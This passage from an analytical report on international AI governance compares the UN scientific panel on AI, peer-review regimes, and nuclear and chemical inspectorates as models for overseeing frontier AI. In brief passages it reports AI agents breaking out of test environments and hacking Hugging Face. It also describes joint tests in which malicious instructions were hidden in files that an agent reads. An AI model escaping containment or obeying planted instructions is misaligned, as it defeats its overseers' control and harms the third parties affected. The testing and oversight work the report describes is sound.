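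In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the panel's choice of case and its description of it. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, since they had a fixed goal, few legitimate ways to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They say the panel attributed motives to software and drew attention away from the company by writing that agents "willingly" made a "sacrifice" for their group. They would rather governments held developers liable than searched for a technical fix.

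They are right that the wording matters, because a minister who pictures a rogue machine may fund research when a fine would work better. But they disagree with the panel less than it seems. The panel blamed poor security and discussed liability, though it noted that courts would struggle to establish causation and that some losses could be too large for one firm to pay. A company can be at fault for using a training method whose results nobody can fully predict. Liability would give it a reason to find a better method, but someone would still have to do the research.

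Two days after the brief appeared, Bengio called at the Security Council for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The panel may not prescribe policy, but its members serve in a personal capacity and hold their own views on it. Governments that dislike licensing will probably not separate those views from the panel's work as clearly as the mandate does.

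A later brief, in November, was much less contentious. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, and that they can use test sets developed with native speakers to check how a system performs in their own languages. These findings are useful to the many states that will never host a frontier laboratory, and give them a reason to keep supporting the panel.

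### The International AI Safety Report

Before the UN panel, governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned another shared assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. According to an encyclopedia entry, *International AI Safety Report*, the first edition came out in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and an update followed in October. The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

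Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report states that its more than 100 independent experts had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The panel connected governments to the work but gave them no right to approve it.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
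|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two existing organisations, 1988 | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 |
| Subject | Climate change | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI |
| Role of governments in staffing | Nominate authors and elect the bureau that picks them | Appoint the 40 members | Nominate the advisory panel |
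| Final say over the text | Governments, for the summary | The panel | The experts |
| Pace | Six or seven years per assessment | Annual reports, with briefs in between | About one edition a year, with updates |

The two AI assessments suit different readers. The second edition of the safety report concentrates on general-purpose models. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UN's preliminary report has fewer than 50 pages before its references and also covers farming, schools, culture and children's rights. A specialist writing a safety standard will get more from the longer report, but a diplomat from a country that had no part in the Bletchley summit has more reason to trust the UN's, because that country had a vote on who wrote it.

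The UN panel's report and the safety report also overlap a good deal. Both involve Bengio, and the UN panel cites the safety report for the claim that safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill, so finding that claim in both reports is not independent confirmation of it. If the reports disagree, states may quote whichever one they prefer.

For now, the UN panel and the safety report complement each other more than they compete. The panel can draw on detailed technical work that it had no time to do, and the report's findings reach states outside its original group. But a mistake in one can easily pass into the other. Separate leadership would make the second assessment a better check on the first, although few people are qualified to lead either.

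### Independence and funding

Oweke argues that too much government involvement damages a scientific panel's credibility, while too little can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers. The UN panel is at greater risk of irrelevance, since governments neither write its rules nor approve its text. Oweke thinks it can still earn governments' trust by being open about its procedures, representing diverse views, and setting strict methods for choosing evidence and reviewing drafts.

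The preliminary report did not go far enough for Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. It names the panel's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. It does not give the amounts or any conditions, and it contains no declarations of members' interests. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so this criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea. (The site that published it, Tech Policy Press, has also received Omidyar money.)

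The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee that can exclude members from particular decisions. They also propose pooled funding, so that no donor's money is tied to a particular report, and a clearer separation between the scientists and the UN office that runs the secretariat.

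Tucker and colleagues also object that the report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more space than the everyday harms of existing systems. The panel did not explain how it chose this emphasis, which matches the research interests of some prominent members. Tucker and colleagues do not question those members' integrity, but they want the panel to publish its method and set out competing views where members disagree. The panel could easily do both before the next annual report, without the General Assembly's permission.

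In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed also reported that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper's findings.

A conflict of interest does not prove that anyone changed a finding, and a panel controlled by OpenAI would probably not have opened its series of briefs with the company's worst embarrassment of the year. But donors who worry about powerful AI may support scientists who share that worry, and the panel could then choose topics accordingly without anyone asking it to. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings, but these safeguards against interference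 by UN officials do not address the influence of donors.

### No right to company data

Even an independent panel would depend on what companies decide to publish, because it cannot require a developer to hand over test results, logs or an unreleased model. It could examine the Hugging Face breach because the companies had disclosed it and METR had investigated. It would be unable to review a similar incident that a company kept secret.

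Scientific assessment is harder for AI than for climate change because some of the evidence can be produced only if a company cooperates. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's permission. AI researchers can, for example, train a program to judge from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest, but if the model is closed, they need the developer to give them access to that activity.

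Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of inconsistency because it criticises developers for assessing themselves but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. The panel has few alternatives, but it could say, for each important claim, whether only the developer had tested it or an outsider had repeated the test. It could also list the information that companies had not provided when asked, which would be very useful to a government drafting a disclosure law.

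The General Assembly could give the panel a formal right to request data, but companies would have to comply only if their own governments required it. Outside scientists would also be unable to check conclusions based on confidential data. It would probably work better if national testing institutes, or international inspectors if governments create them, examined the models under secrecy rules and published as much as they safely could. The panel could then assess their findings alongside other research.

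## Common standards and peer review

Even if scientists agree that a model is dangerous, someone has to decide what its developer must do about it, and other countries have to hold the developer to that decision. States do this for airlines and banks without a world regulator. They write common rules, check one another's compliance, and leave punishment to whoever controls something the offender wants, such as permission to land or access to foreign capital.

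### How aviation standards gain force

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards for civil aviation, from pilots' licences to runway lights. Experts draft a standard, governments comment on it, and ICAO's council adopts it by a two-thirds vote. It then takes effect unless a majority of members object. The process takes about two years, which is quick for a treaty body but slow compared with the pace of AI development.

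A state that can't meet a standard must tell the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) how its own practice differs. If the standard requires older airline pilots to have a medical check every six months and a country requires one every year, the country may keep its rule once it has reported the difference. ICAO can't fine it. But under the 1944 convention that founded ICAO, states only have to accept one another's licences and airworthiness certificates if the rules behind them meet the minimum standards, so other governments may turn away a pilot or an aircraft from a country that falls short.

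A state with a weak regulator may not know or admit how far it falls short, so in 1999 ICAO made audits compulsory. Its auditors examine governments, not airlines. They check whether a country has the necessary laws, whether its regulator employs enough qualified inspectors, and whether anyone fixes the problems those inspectors find. ICAO publishes the scores and flags a "significant safety concern" when a regulator lets airlines operate below minimum safety standards.

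States decide whether to ground aircraft. Since 1992 the United States has assessed foreign regulators against ICAO's standards. If a country fails, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones.

In early 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious problems in how Thailand's regulator certified airlines. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai carriers, ICAO publicly flagged Thailand in June, and the United States downgraded its rating in December. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and made its airlines reapply for their certificates. ICAO lifted the flag in 2017, but the United States did not restore its rating until 2025. ICAO supplied the evidence of the problems, and the countries that Thai airlines wanted to fly to gave Thailand a financial reason to fix them.

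The system is weaker when the regulator everyone trusts makes the mistake. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attributes the disasters partly to excessive reliance on the manufacturer certifying its own work, and concludes that AI auditors must be genuinely independent. Other countries had accepted the American certificate, but China and the EU lost confidence in it and acted before the United States did. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the EU closed its airspace to it the next day, and the United States grounded it on 13 March. Refusing to accept a certificate can therefore affect even the strongest country's industry if enough large markets do it.

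### How a small group polices money laundering

Microsoft points out that governments were more willing to make formal treaties when they founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, at the end of the Second World War, than they are today. The G7 did not use a treaty when it created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. The FATF has about 40 members and 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to know who their customers are. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to follow the recommendations, most through regional bodies modelled on the FATF.

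The members evaluate one another. A team of officials from other countries' finance ministries, police forces and regulators reads the laws of the country under review, visits for about two weeks and interviews officials and bankers. It judges separately whether the laws match the recommendations and whether they work. The members then debate the report and publish it. A country that does badly gets about a year to improve, after which the FATF may put it on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The FATF also keeps a much shorter "black list" and asks governments to take measures against the countries on it.

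Grey-listing carries no official penalty, but banks and investors read the list. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing pushed countries to pass the laws the FATF wanted, partly because international banks made business with them more expensive. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that a listed country's capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP on average. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found a smaller effect in data on payments between banks, with listed countries receiving up to 10% fewer payments from abroad and little sign of damage to trade. The effect of listing is hard to separate from that of the bad news that led to it, so the larger estimate in particular should be treated with some caution.

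FATF listing has mostly harmed non-members. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF listed 23 countries and territories, none of which was a member at the time. They had not written the rules, and many were small or poor. When a foreign bank stops doing business with a country, it also hurts migrants who send money home and charities that work there. By contrast, the FATF never listed the United States, although a 2016 evaluation rated it non-compliant with the standard on identifying companies' real owners. The FATF has since listed a few of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa. In 2024 it changed its criteria to concentrate on members and richer countries and to give the poorest more time.

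Better laws do not necessarily reduce crime. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that the whole anti-money laundering system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. A similar system for AI could easily fail in the same way, with every country passing a frontier AI law without making any model safer.

Banking supervision relies even more on national law. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors founded in 1974, has no legal authority, but it agrees on how much capital banks should hold against losses, and governments copy the figures into their own rules. Many countries outside the committee have done so because foreign banks and investors expect it. The committee also grades its members' rules against the agreed standards. In 2014 it found the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", the lowest grade it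 had given, but the EU suffered no formal penalty. This arrangement works well when a country wants its banks to look sound, but it gives the other members little power over a member with a large economy that wants softer rules.

### What the AI arrangements are missing

In both ICAO and the FATF, outside reviewers do the checking, they have access to what they need to examine, and there are consequences for failing. Each of the AI arrangements lacks at least one of these features.

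| Arrangement | Outside check | Access | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Auditors examine national regulators | Members have agreed to audits | Other states restrict flights |
| FATF | Officials from other countries evaluate governments | Members accept visits and interviews | Listing, which makes banks and investors wary |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | None | Only what a company chooses to write | None |
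| Council of Europe convention | Each state appoints its own overseer and reports to the others | No right to inspect a developer | Discussion among the parties |
| ISO and IEC standard for managing AI | Certifiers whom the company hires | The company's procedures and records | Loss of a certificate |
| Network of testing institutes | Joint tests, so far mainly of methods | By agreement with developers | None |

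### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's code of conduct for AI developers lists 11 actions, and the OECD's reporting framework asks companies to describe how they carry them out. It covers topics including risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. Organizations filed 25 reports in 2025 and 35 more by the end of November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea filed in both years, and the operator of the Paris metro first filed in 2026. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, eight from Japan, seven from the United States and none from China.

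Nobody checks the answers that companies submit. The OECD publishes them in full and does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them first. A participating company may use the framework's brand, but the brand does not certify that the company follows the code. If a developer tested only half its models for dangerous capabilities but reported testing them all, readers could not tell from the report that the claim was false.

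In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the framework, which is simpler for small businesses and has separate questions for companies that build models and companies that use them. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026), but fewer than half had filed reports by the end of November. Amazon and Mistral AI, a French model developer, were among those that had not. Recruiting small firms may help them manage AI better, but for frontier oversight, carefully checking half a dozen reports would be more useful than collecting another 50 unverified ones.

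The OECD already runs a tougher process under its convention against bribing foreign officials. Governments take turns examining one another, and the examiners visit the country and question its prosecutors. The G7 could ask for similar reviews of AI oversight, in which British and Japanese officials, for example, would examine how the US government checks developers' claims. These reviews would not require a new organisation, but they would be of little use without a serious domestic system to examine, and the September commitment at the White House left audits to the companies' own boards.

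### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of these AI arrangements that could become binding international law, and it is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 21 parties had signed by late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada but not China, and only the EU had ratified. Because a three-month waiting period follows the fifth ratification, the convention cannot take effect before February 2027.

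The exemptions matter more for frontier AI than the delay does. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of the European Union, 2024) excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to AI that protects their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because of that exception, the convention might cover the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environments and hacked Hugging Face, but it would probably not cover an unreleased model that stayed in its test environment, however dangerous the model was.

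States must address the risks that private companies create, but they can choose between applying the convention's principles to companies and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through its existing AI Act, so ratification gave it few new duties regarding companies. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova reviewed the available negotiating documents and found that drafting had lowered the level of protection.

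Each party must appoint an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. Each party must also report to the others within two years and periodically after that. The parties meet to discuss problems and can make recommendations, but none of them can send an auditor to another, and the treaty contains no penalties. The reports could still become the basis for a proper peer review, because the parties will decide their format and how to handle them. The parties could agree, without amending the treaty, to send questions back or invite experts from other countries.

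### Technical standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. National standards bodies send experts, many of them company employees, who agree on texts that anyone may adopt. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibility for risks, documenting decisions and correcting mistakes.

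Companies can have their compliance with this standard audited, unlike their Hiroshima reports. They hire an accredited certifier, who reads their records and interviews their staff. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. But the certifier examines how a company manages AI, not what a particular model can do, so a developer could follow every procedure and still release a model that helps attackers.

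Voluntary standards gain force when governments or buyers require them. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, so an ISO text can end up in the law of a country that had little part in writing it. Buyers can also demand a certificate before they sign a contract. But no ISO standard yet specifies the level at which a frontier AI model's ability to, say, hack operating systems becomes unacceptable. Setting that level is partly a political decision, which a committee of engineers has little authority to make.

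Letting the company choose its certifier is a further weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum would exclude evaluators that a frontier company owns or that do other significant business with it, and would ban payment that depends on the findings. It also wants each company to give several organisations access, so that they can say where they disagree. These conditions are sensible, and an international standard for frontier evaluators could include them before there is agreement on what counts as a dangerous model.

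### The network of testing institutes

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science know more about testing models than those of any other arrangement. They are institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and the UK government took over as coordinator.

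The new name fits what the network does. Its guidance helps outside evaluators produce results that others can compare, which any common rule would require. But the members do not all want the same thing from the network. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, wrote that the institute would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. ICAO's members also pursue their own interests, but the statement suggests that the US government sees the network more as a place to shape testing methods than as a future regulator of American companies.

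By November 2026 the network had published three joint tests. The United States helped lead the first, in 2024, but did not take part in the third, whose results came out in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members carried out the third test. Singapore led the work on whether AI agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and the United Kingdom led the work on hacking.

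For the fraud and leakage tests, the institutes assembled about 160 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks asked an agent to do something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read. A third kind was innocent but risky, such as posting tweets from a file when one of them contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk. Two models acted as the agent and two others judged the results, and people then checked the judgments.

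The report does not name the models. Its stated purpose was to learn how to test agents, and the results were secondary. This makes sense for a young science, and developers may cooperate more readily when poor results won't be publicly linked to them. But auditors have to name those who fail so that others can act on the findings. If ICAO had reported in 2015 that "Country A" had problems with its airline certificates, Japan would not have known which country's flights to block.

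Another problem with the network, which the FATF's critics would recognise, is that the members best placed to notice the automated judges' mistakes had the least control over the testing tools. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) traced each member's role in the three tests and found that the institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, translated others into Kiswahili and checked answers, but there is no record that it ran a model. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

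Canada has no record of running models in these tests either, so poverty does not fully explain the division. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that both countries may have chosen their roles. They recommend that every participant lead at least part of a test, have direct access to the models, and keep the right to publish separately. This would cost more and take longer, but a developer or its government would find it much harder to dismiss a result that several institutes had reproduced.

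Access to unreleased models still depends on developers' consent. The largest companies promised in September to give outside evaluators access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. If evaluators are not allowed to publish, or see only a model the company has already decided to release, governments will learn little they can act on.

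### Whether the EU market could supply the consequence

The EU comes close to having an AI equivalent of the power to refuse a flight, though no AI body fully has one. Its AI Act applies to a company anywhere in the world that offers a model in the EU, a market of about 450 million people. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

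The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These powers apply only to the EU market and, under the Act's timetable, began in August 2026. The Commission's AI Office, which exercises them, also belongs to the testing network and was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

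The network and the EU could work together much as ICAO and the United States did over Thailand. Suppose the institutes agreed on a test for whether a model can break into major operating systems without help. A developer applies to sell a new model in Europe, the AI Office runs the test, and the model fails. The Commission blocks the sale until the developer adds safeguards that work. Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom accept the finding and do the same, without repeating the whole evaluation. The developer loses several rich markets at once, without any need for a new treaty. Each country would still need a domestic law that let it block the sale, which most of them do not have.

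Some of these countries may want such a law. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the governments behind the September call asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI. A wider group of countries would also make it harder for a company to withhold its products from them. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about European rules, and seems to have judged that it could do without those users for a while. Doing without users would be harder if the same rule covered most of its customers outside the United States.

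A country also loses more by refusing a model than by refusing a flight. A passenger who can't fly with a Thai airline can book with another, whereas a European hospital or software company that loses the best model has to use a worse one and may fall behind its competitors. The US government could also retaliate, since the Trump administration has already threatened tariffs over foreign rules for American technology companies. In June it showed that it could make American models unavailable worldwide, so other countries depend on the US for access to models, while American developers depend on those countries for access to their markets.

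Controlling market access also leaves the same gap as sector regulation, since a model can do damage before anyone buys it. An airline has to land somewhere to earn money from a route, but a developer can use a model for its own research without offering it in Europe. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The EU could make a company's safety practices a condition for selling its other products, much as aviation authorities assess a country's whole regulator before they admit its airlines. That would give the company a reason to open its laboratory, but someone would still have to check its declarations on site.

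## Inspection and verification

Governments let international inspectors check their declarations about nuclear material and chemical weapons on site, but not those about biological weapons. These three cases are the best evidence on what an AI inspectorate would need and how long it might take to build.

### Five things an inspectorate needs

Verifying a country's promise not to turn its reactor fuel into bombs requires five things. The country has to declare what will be checked, in this case how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where. There has to be a measurable limit, so that inspectors with the right instruments can tell whether any is missing. Inspectors need access both to the declared sites and to places where the country says there is nothing to inspect. Someone has to train and pay enough inspectors. And a body with some authority has to receive their findings and act on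 them.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared object | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Weapons, and plants that handle listed chemicals | Voluntary yearly reports |
| Measurable limit | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Mostly quantities of listed chemicals | None, because the ban depends on purpose |
| Access | Routine inspections, and wider access in states that accept the 1997 protocol | Routine inspections, and challenge inspections at short notice | None |
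| Inspectorate | About 200 inspectors in a staff of about 2,560 | About 500 staff | None; a support unit of about four people |
| Who acts on findings | A board of 35 states, then the Security Council | The organisation's members, then the Security Council | The Security Council |
| Yearly budget | €442 million, with €171 million for verification | Roughly €80 million | Roughly $2 million |
| Time taken | Proposed in 1953, founded in 1957, compulsory inspections from 1970 | Talks from 1980, treaty in 1993, inspections from 1997 | Treaty in 1972, talks on inspections failed in 2001 |

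### Nuclear inspectors gained their powers slowly

The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have avoided part of the inspection problem by putting an international authority in charge of all dangerous nuclear work. Any national plant doing such work would then have been a violation, whatever its owner intended. But the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Hatz also lists worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics among the reasons support for the plan eroded.

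In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency that would collect nuclear material from advanced countries and supply it to others for medicine, farming and power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Trevor Findlay explains in the nuclear chapter of Microsoft's collection that it never became the planned clearing house, because the United States and the Soviet Union preferred to supply other countries directly. It turned to inspections, which were voluntary at first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which grew out of an Irish proposal, made them compulsory from 1970 for members without nuclear weapons.

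A general duty to admit inspectors came about 16 years after Eisenhower's speech, and the five recognised nuclear powers still have no such duty. An AI treaty on the same terms would exempt the United States and China.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares a country's records with its own measurements. Its inspectors seal containers, take samples and install cameras that keep recording after they leave. How often they return depends on how quickly the country could obtain material for a bomb. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) classes a route to a bomb as "near term" if it would take two years or less, and gives shorter routes more attention.

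In 1991, after the Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work took place at sites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting, in buildings next to the ones its inspectors visited, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. The IAEA had made some mistakes, but most of the blame lay with an inspection system that focused on what governments chose to declare.

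The IAEA could make some improvements to inspections under its existing agreements, but others required new legal authority. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes a five-year effort to define that authority. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. With it, the IAEA can draw conclusions about whether a country has undeclared nuclear material, as well as whether declared material has gone missing.

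Each country decides for itself whether to accept the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with inspection agreements had brought it into force. The agency has also struggled to close an older loophole, which let countries with very little nuclear material sign a version of the rules that suspended most reporting and inspection. Its board tightened that version in 2005, but 20 years later 13 states still had the old one, and the agency says it can no longer draw any conclusion about them. An existing body can gain new powers, but it may have to persuade its members one at a time.

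### What happens after inspectors raise the alarm

The IAEA's board can find a country in violation by a simple majority, and no member has a veto. It has reported Iraq, North Korea and Iran to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the measure.

On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran was not complying with its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined. Inspectors had been due to visit an enrichment plant, which Iran had only just told them about, on the day the bombing began. They never got there, and the agency does not know exactly where the plant is, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency also cannot check what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to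 near weapons grade, which inspectors would normally verify every month.

A year after that finding, the board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution noting that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted nothing to weapons. The resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), still did not say when the board would send its report to the Security Council. In November, Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) that Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the attacks.

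Inspections let other governments know precisely what the agency could no longer track, but they could not make Iran cooperate or stop other states from using force. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States is threatening to attack it again. An AI inspectorate could face the same difficulty if governments saw its findings as grounds for an attack.

### The chemical convention had inspectors from the start

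Governments began working on a chemical weapons treaty in Geneva in 1980, opened it for signature in January 1993 and brought it into force in April 1997. The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which now has 193 members. Findlay recommends founding an agency directly from its treaty in this way. The IAEA, by contrast, is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is one reason its members have such different obligations.

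OPCW members declare their chemical weapons and the plants that handle certain listed chemicals. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023, 11 years after the extended deadline. Inspectors also make routine visits to ordinary chemical plants. The chemical industry helped design these visits and hosted trial inspections before governments finished the treaty. By contrast, the IAEA limited its dealings with nuclear companies, which Findlay considers a mistake.

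A member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The target cannot refuse, and the OPCW's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Yet no member has ever requested one. A government whose accusation proved unfounded would look foolish, and it might face an inspection in return soon afterwards.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which the OPCW and several governments removed and destroyed. The declaration was incomplete. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council.

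OPCW members voted in 2018 to let the organisation itself identify who carried out chemical attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The Assad government kept denying that it had used chemical weapons until it fell in December 2024. Its forces had also used chlorine, which no treaty could ban outright because countries need it to purify water. Inspectors can count barrels of sarin, but when they find chlorine they have to determine its intended use.

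### The biological convention still has none

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate to verify that members comply. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after defectors had described it to Western governments.

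In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits and an inspectorate. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch violators and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Members set up a new working group in 2022 to look at compliance and other issues, but it had not agreed on a package of measures by the end of 2024.

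The American objection had some merit. A weapons programme can begin with a tiny sample and grow it in the same equipment that a vaccine factory uses, so an inspector may find nothing that is illegal in itself. But after more than 50 years and one enormous violation, the convention's members still have not added inspections, and its support unit has only a handful of staff.

### Time, cost and the choice between old and new

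The IAEA gained its widest powers after Iraq deceived it, and the OPCW gained the power to name attackers after Syria did the same. Both already had inspectors, budgets and legal agreements that members could strengthen. This is good evidence for extending an existing body if it already carries out inspections, but the UN's scientific panel and the OECD's AI programme do not. Governments that expected either to become an inspectorate after a disaster would be relying on a kind of change that has never happened under the Biological Weapons Convention.

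A new inspectorate could begin with weak powers and gain more after something went wrong, as the IAEA did, but counting on this is risky. The IAEA gained powers after the discovery of a secret nuclear programme in Iraq, which had just lost a war, and the 1997 protocol that expanded those powers placed its main burdens on countries without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would need the United States to accept inspections much like the biological ones it refused in 2001, when it also had company secrets to protect.

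Money is less of an obstacle. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, including about €25 million for instruments and €12.6 million for laboratory analysis. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 sites. At that rate, the 2026 budget comes to less than €60,000 per activity, including laboratories and analysts. An AI inspectorate would have far fewer sites to visit, though its staff would cost more. Even a tenth of the nuclear verification budget would be more than twice what Brookings thought a research forum like the Global Partnership on AI needed.

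Governments do not always pay even for an inspectorate they value. IAEA members froze its 2026 budget in cash terms, although a record amount of nuclear material is under inspection. The EU complained that members still owed €124.2 million of their 2025 contributions, nearly a third of the total.

### What developers and states could declare

Large computing sites are the closest equivalent in AI to the uranium that nuclear inspectors track. Belfield notes that each nuclear-related good under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making advanced AI chips. Inspectors could therefore count new chips at the factory and follow them to data centres.

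Chips already in use are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which is not meant to be complete, covers about 15% of the chips.

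States could also declare training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking that declared work is what the company says it is and checking for undeclared work elsewhere. At a known site, inspectors could track chip use much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 10 million chip-days in 100 days. If the company declares a training run that used six million and customer services that used three million, it still has to explain the remaining million.

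Uranium accounting has an advantage over accounting for chip use, because missing uranium still exists and inspectors may find it later. A million missing chip-days have already been used, and the only trace may be a model that fits on a few disks. OPCW inspectors could watch chemical weapons being incinerated, but nobody can prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model.

Evaluation results could be a third kind of declaration. To trust them, inspectors need to know that the company tested the same model it later deployed. They could compare digital fingerprints of the tested and deployed versions, since any change to the model would change its fingerprint. A match would show that the two versions were identical, but not that the test was any good.

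### What nobody can measure reliably

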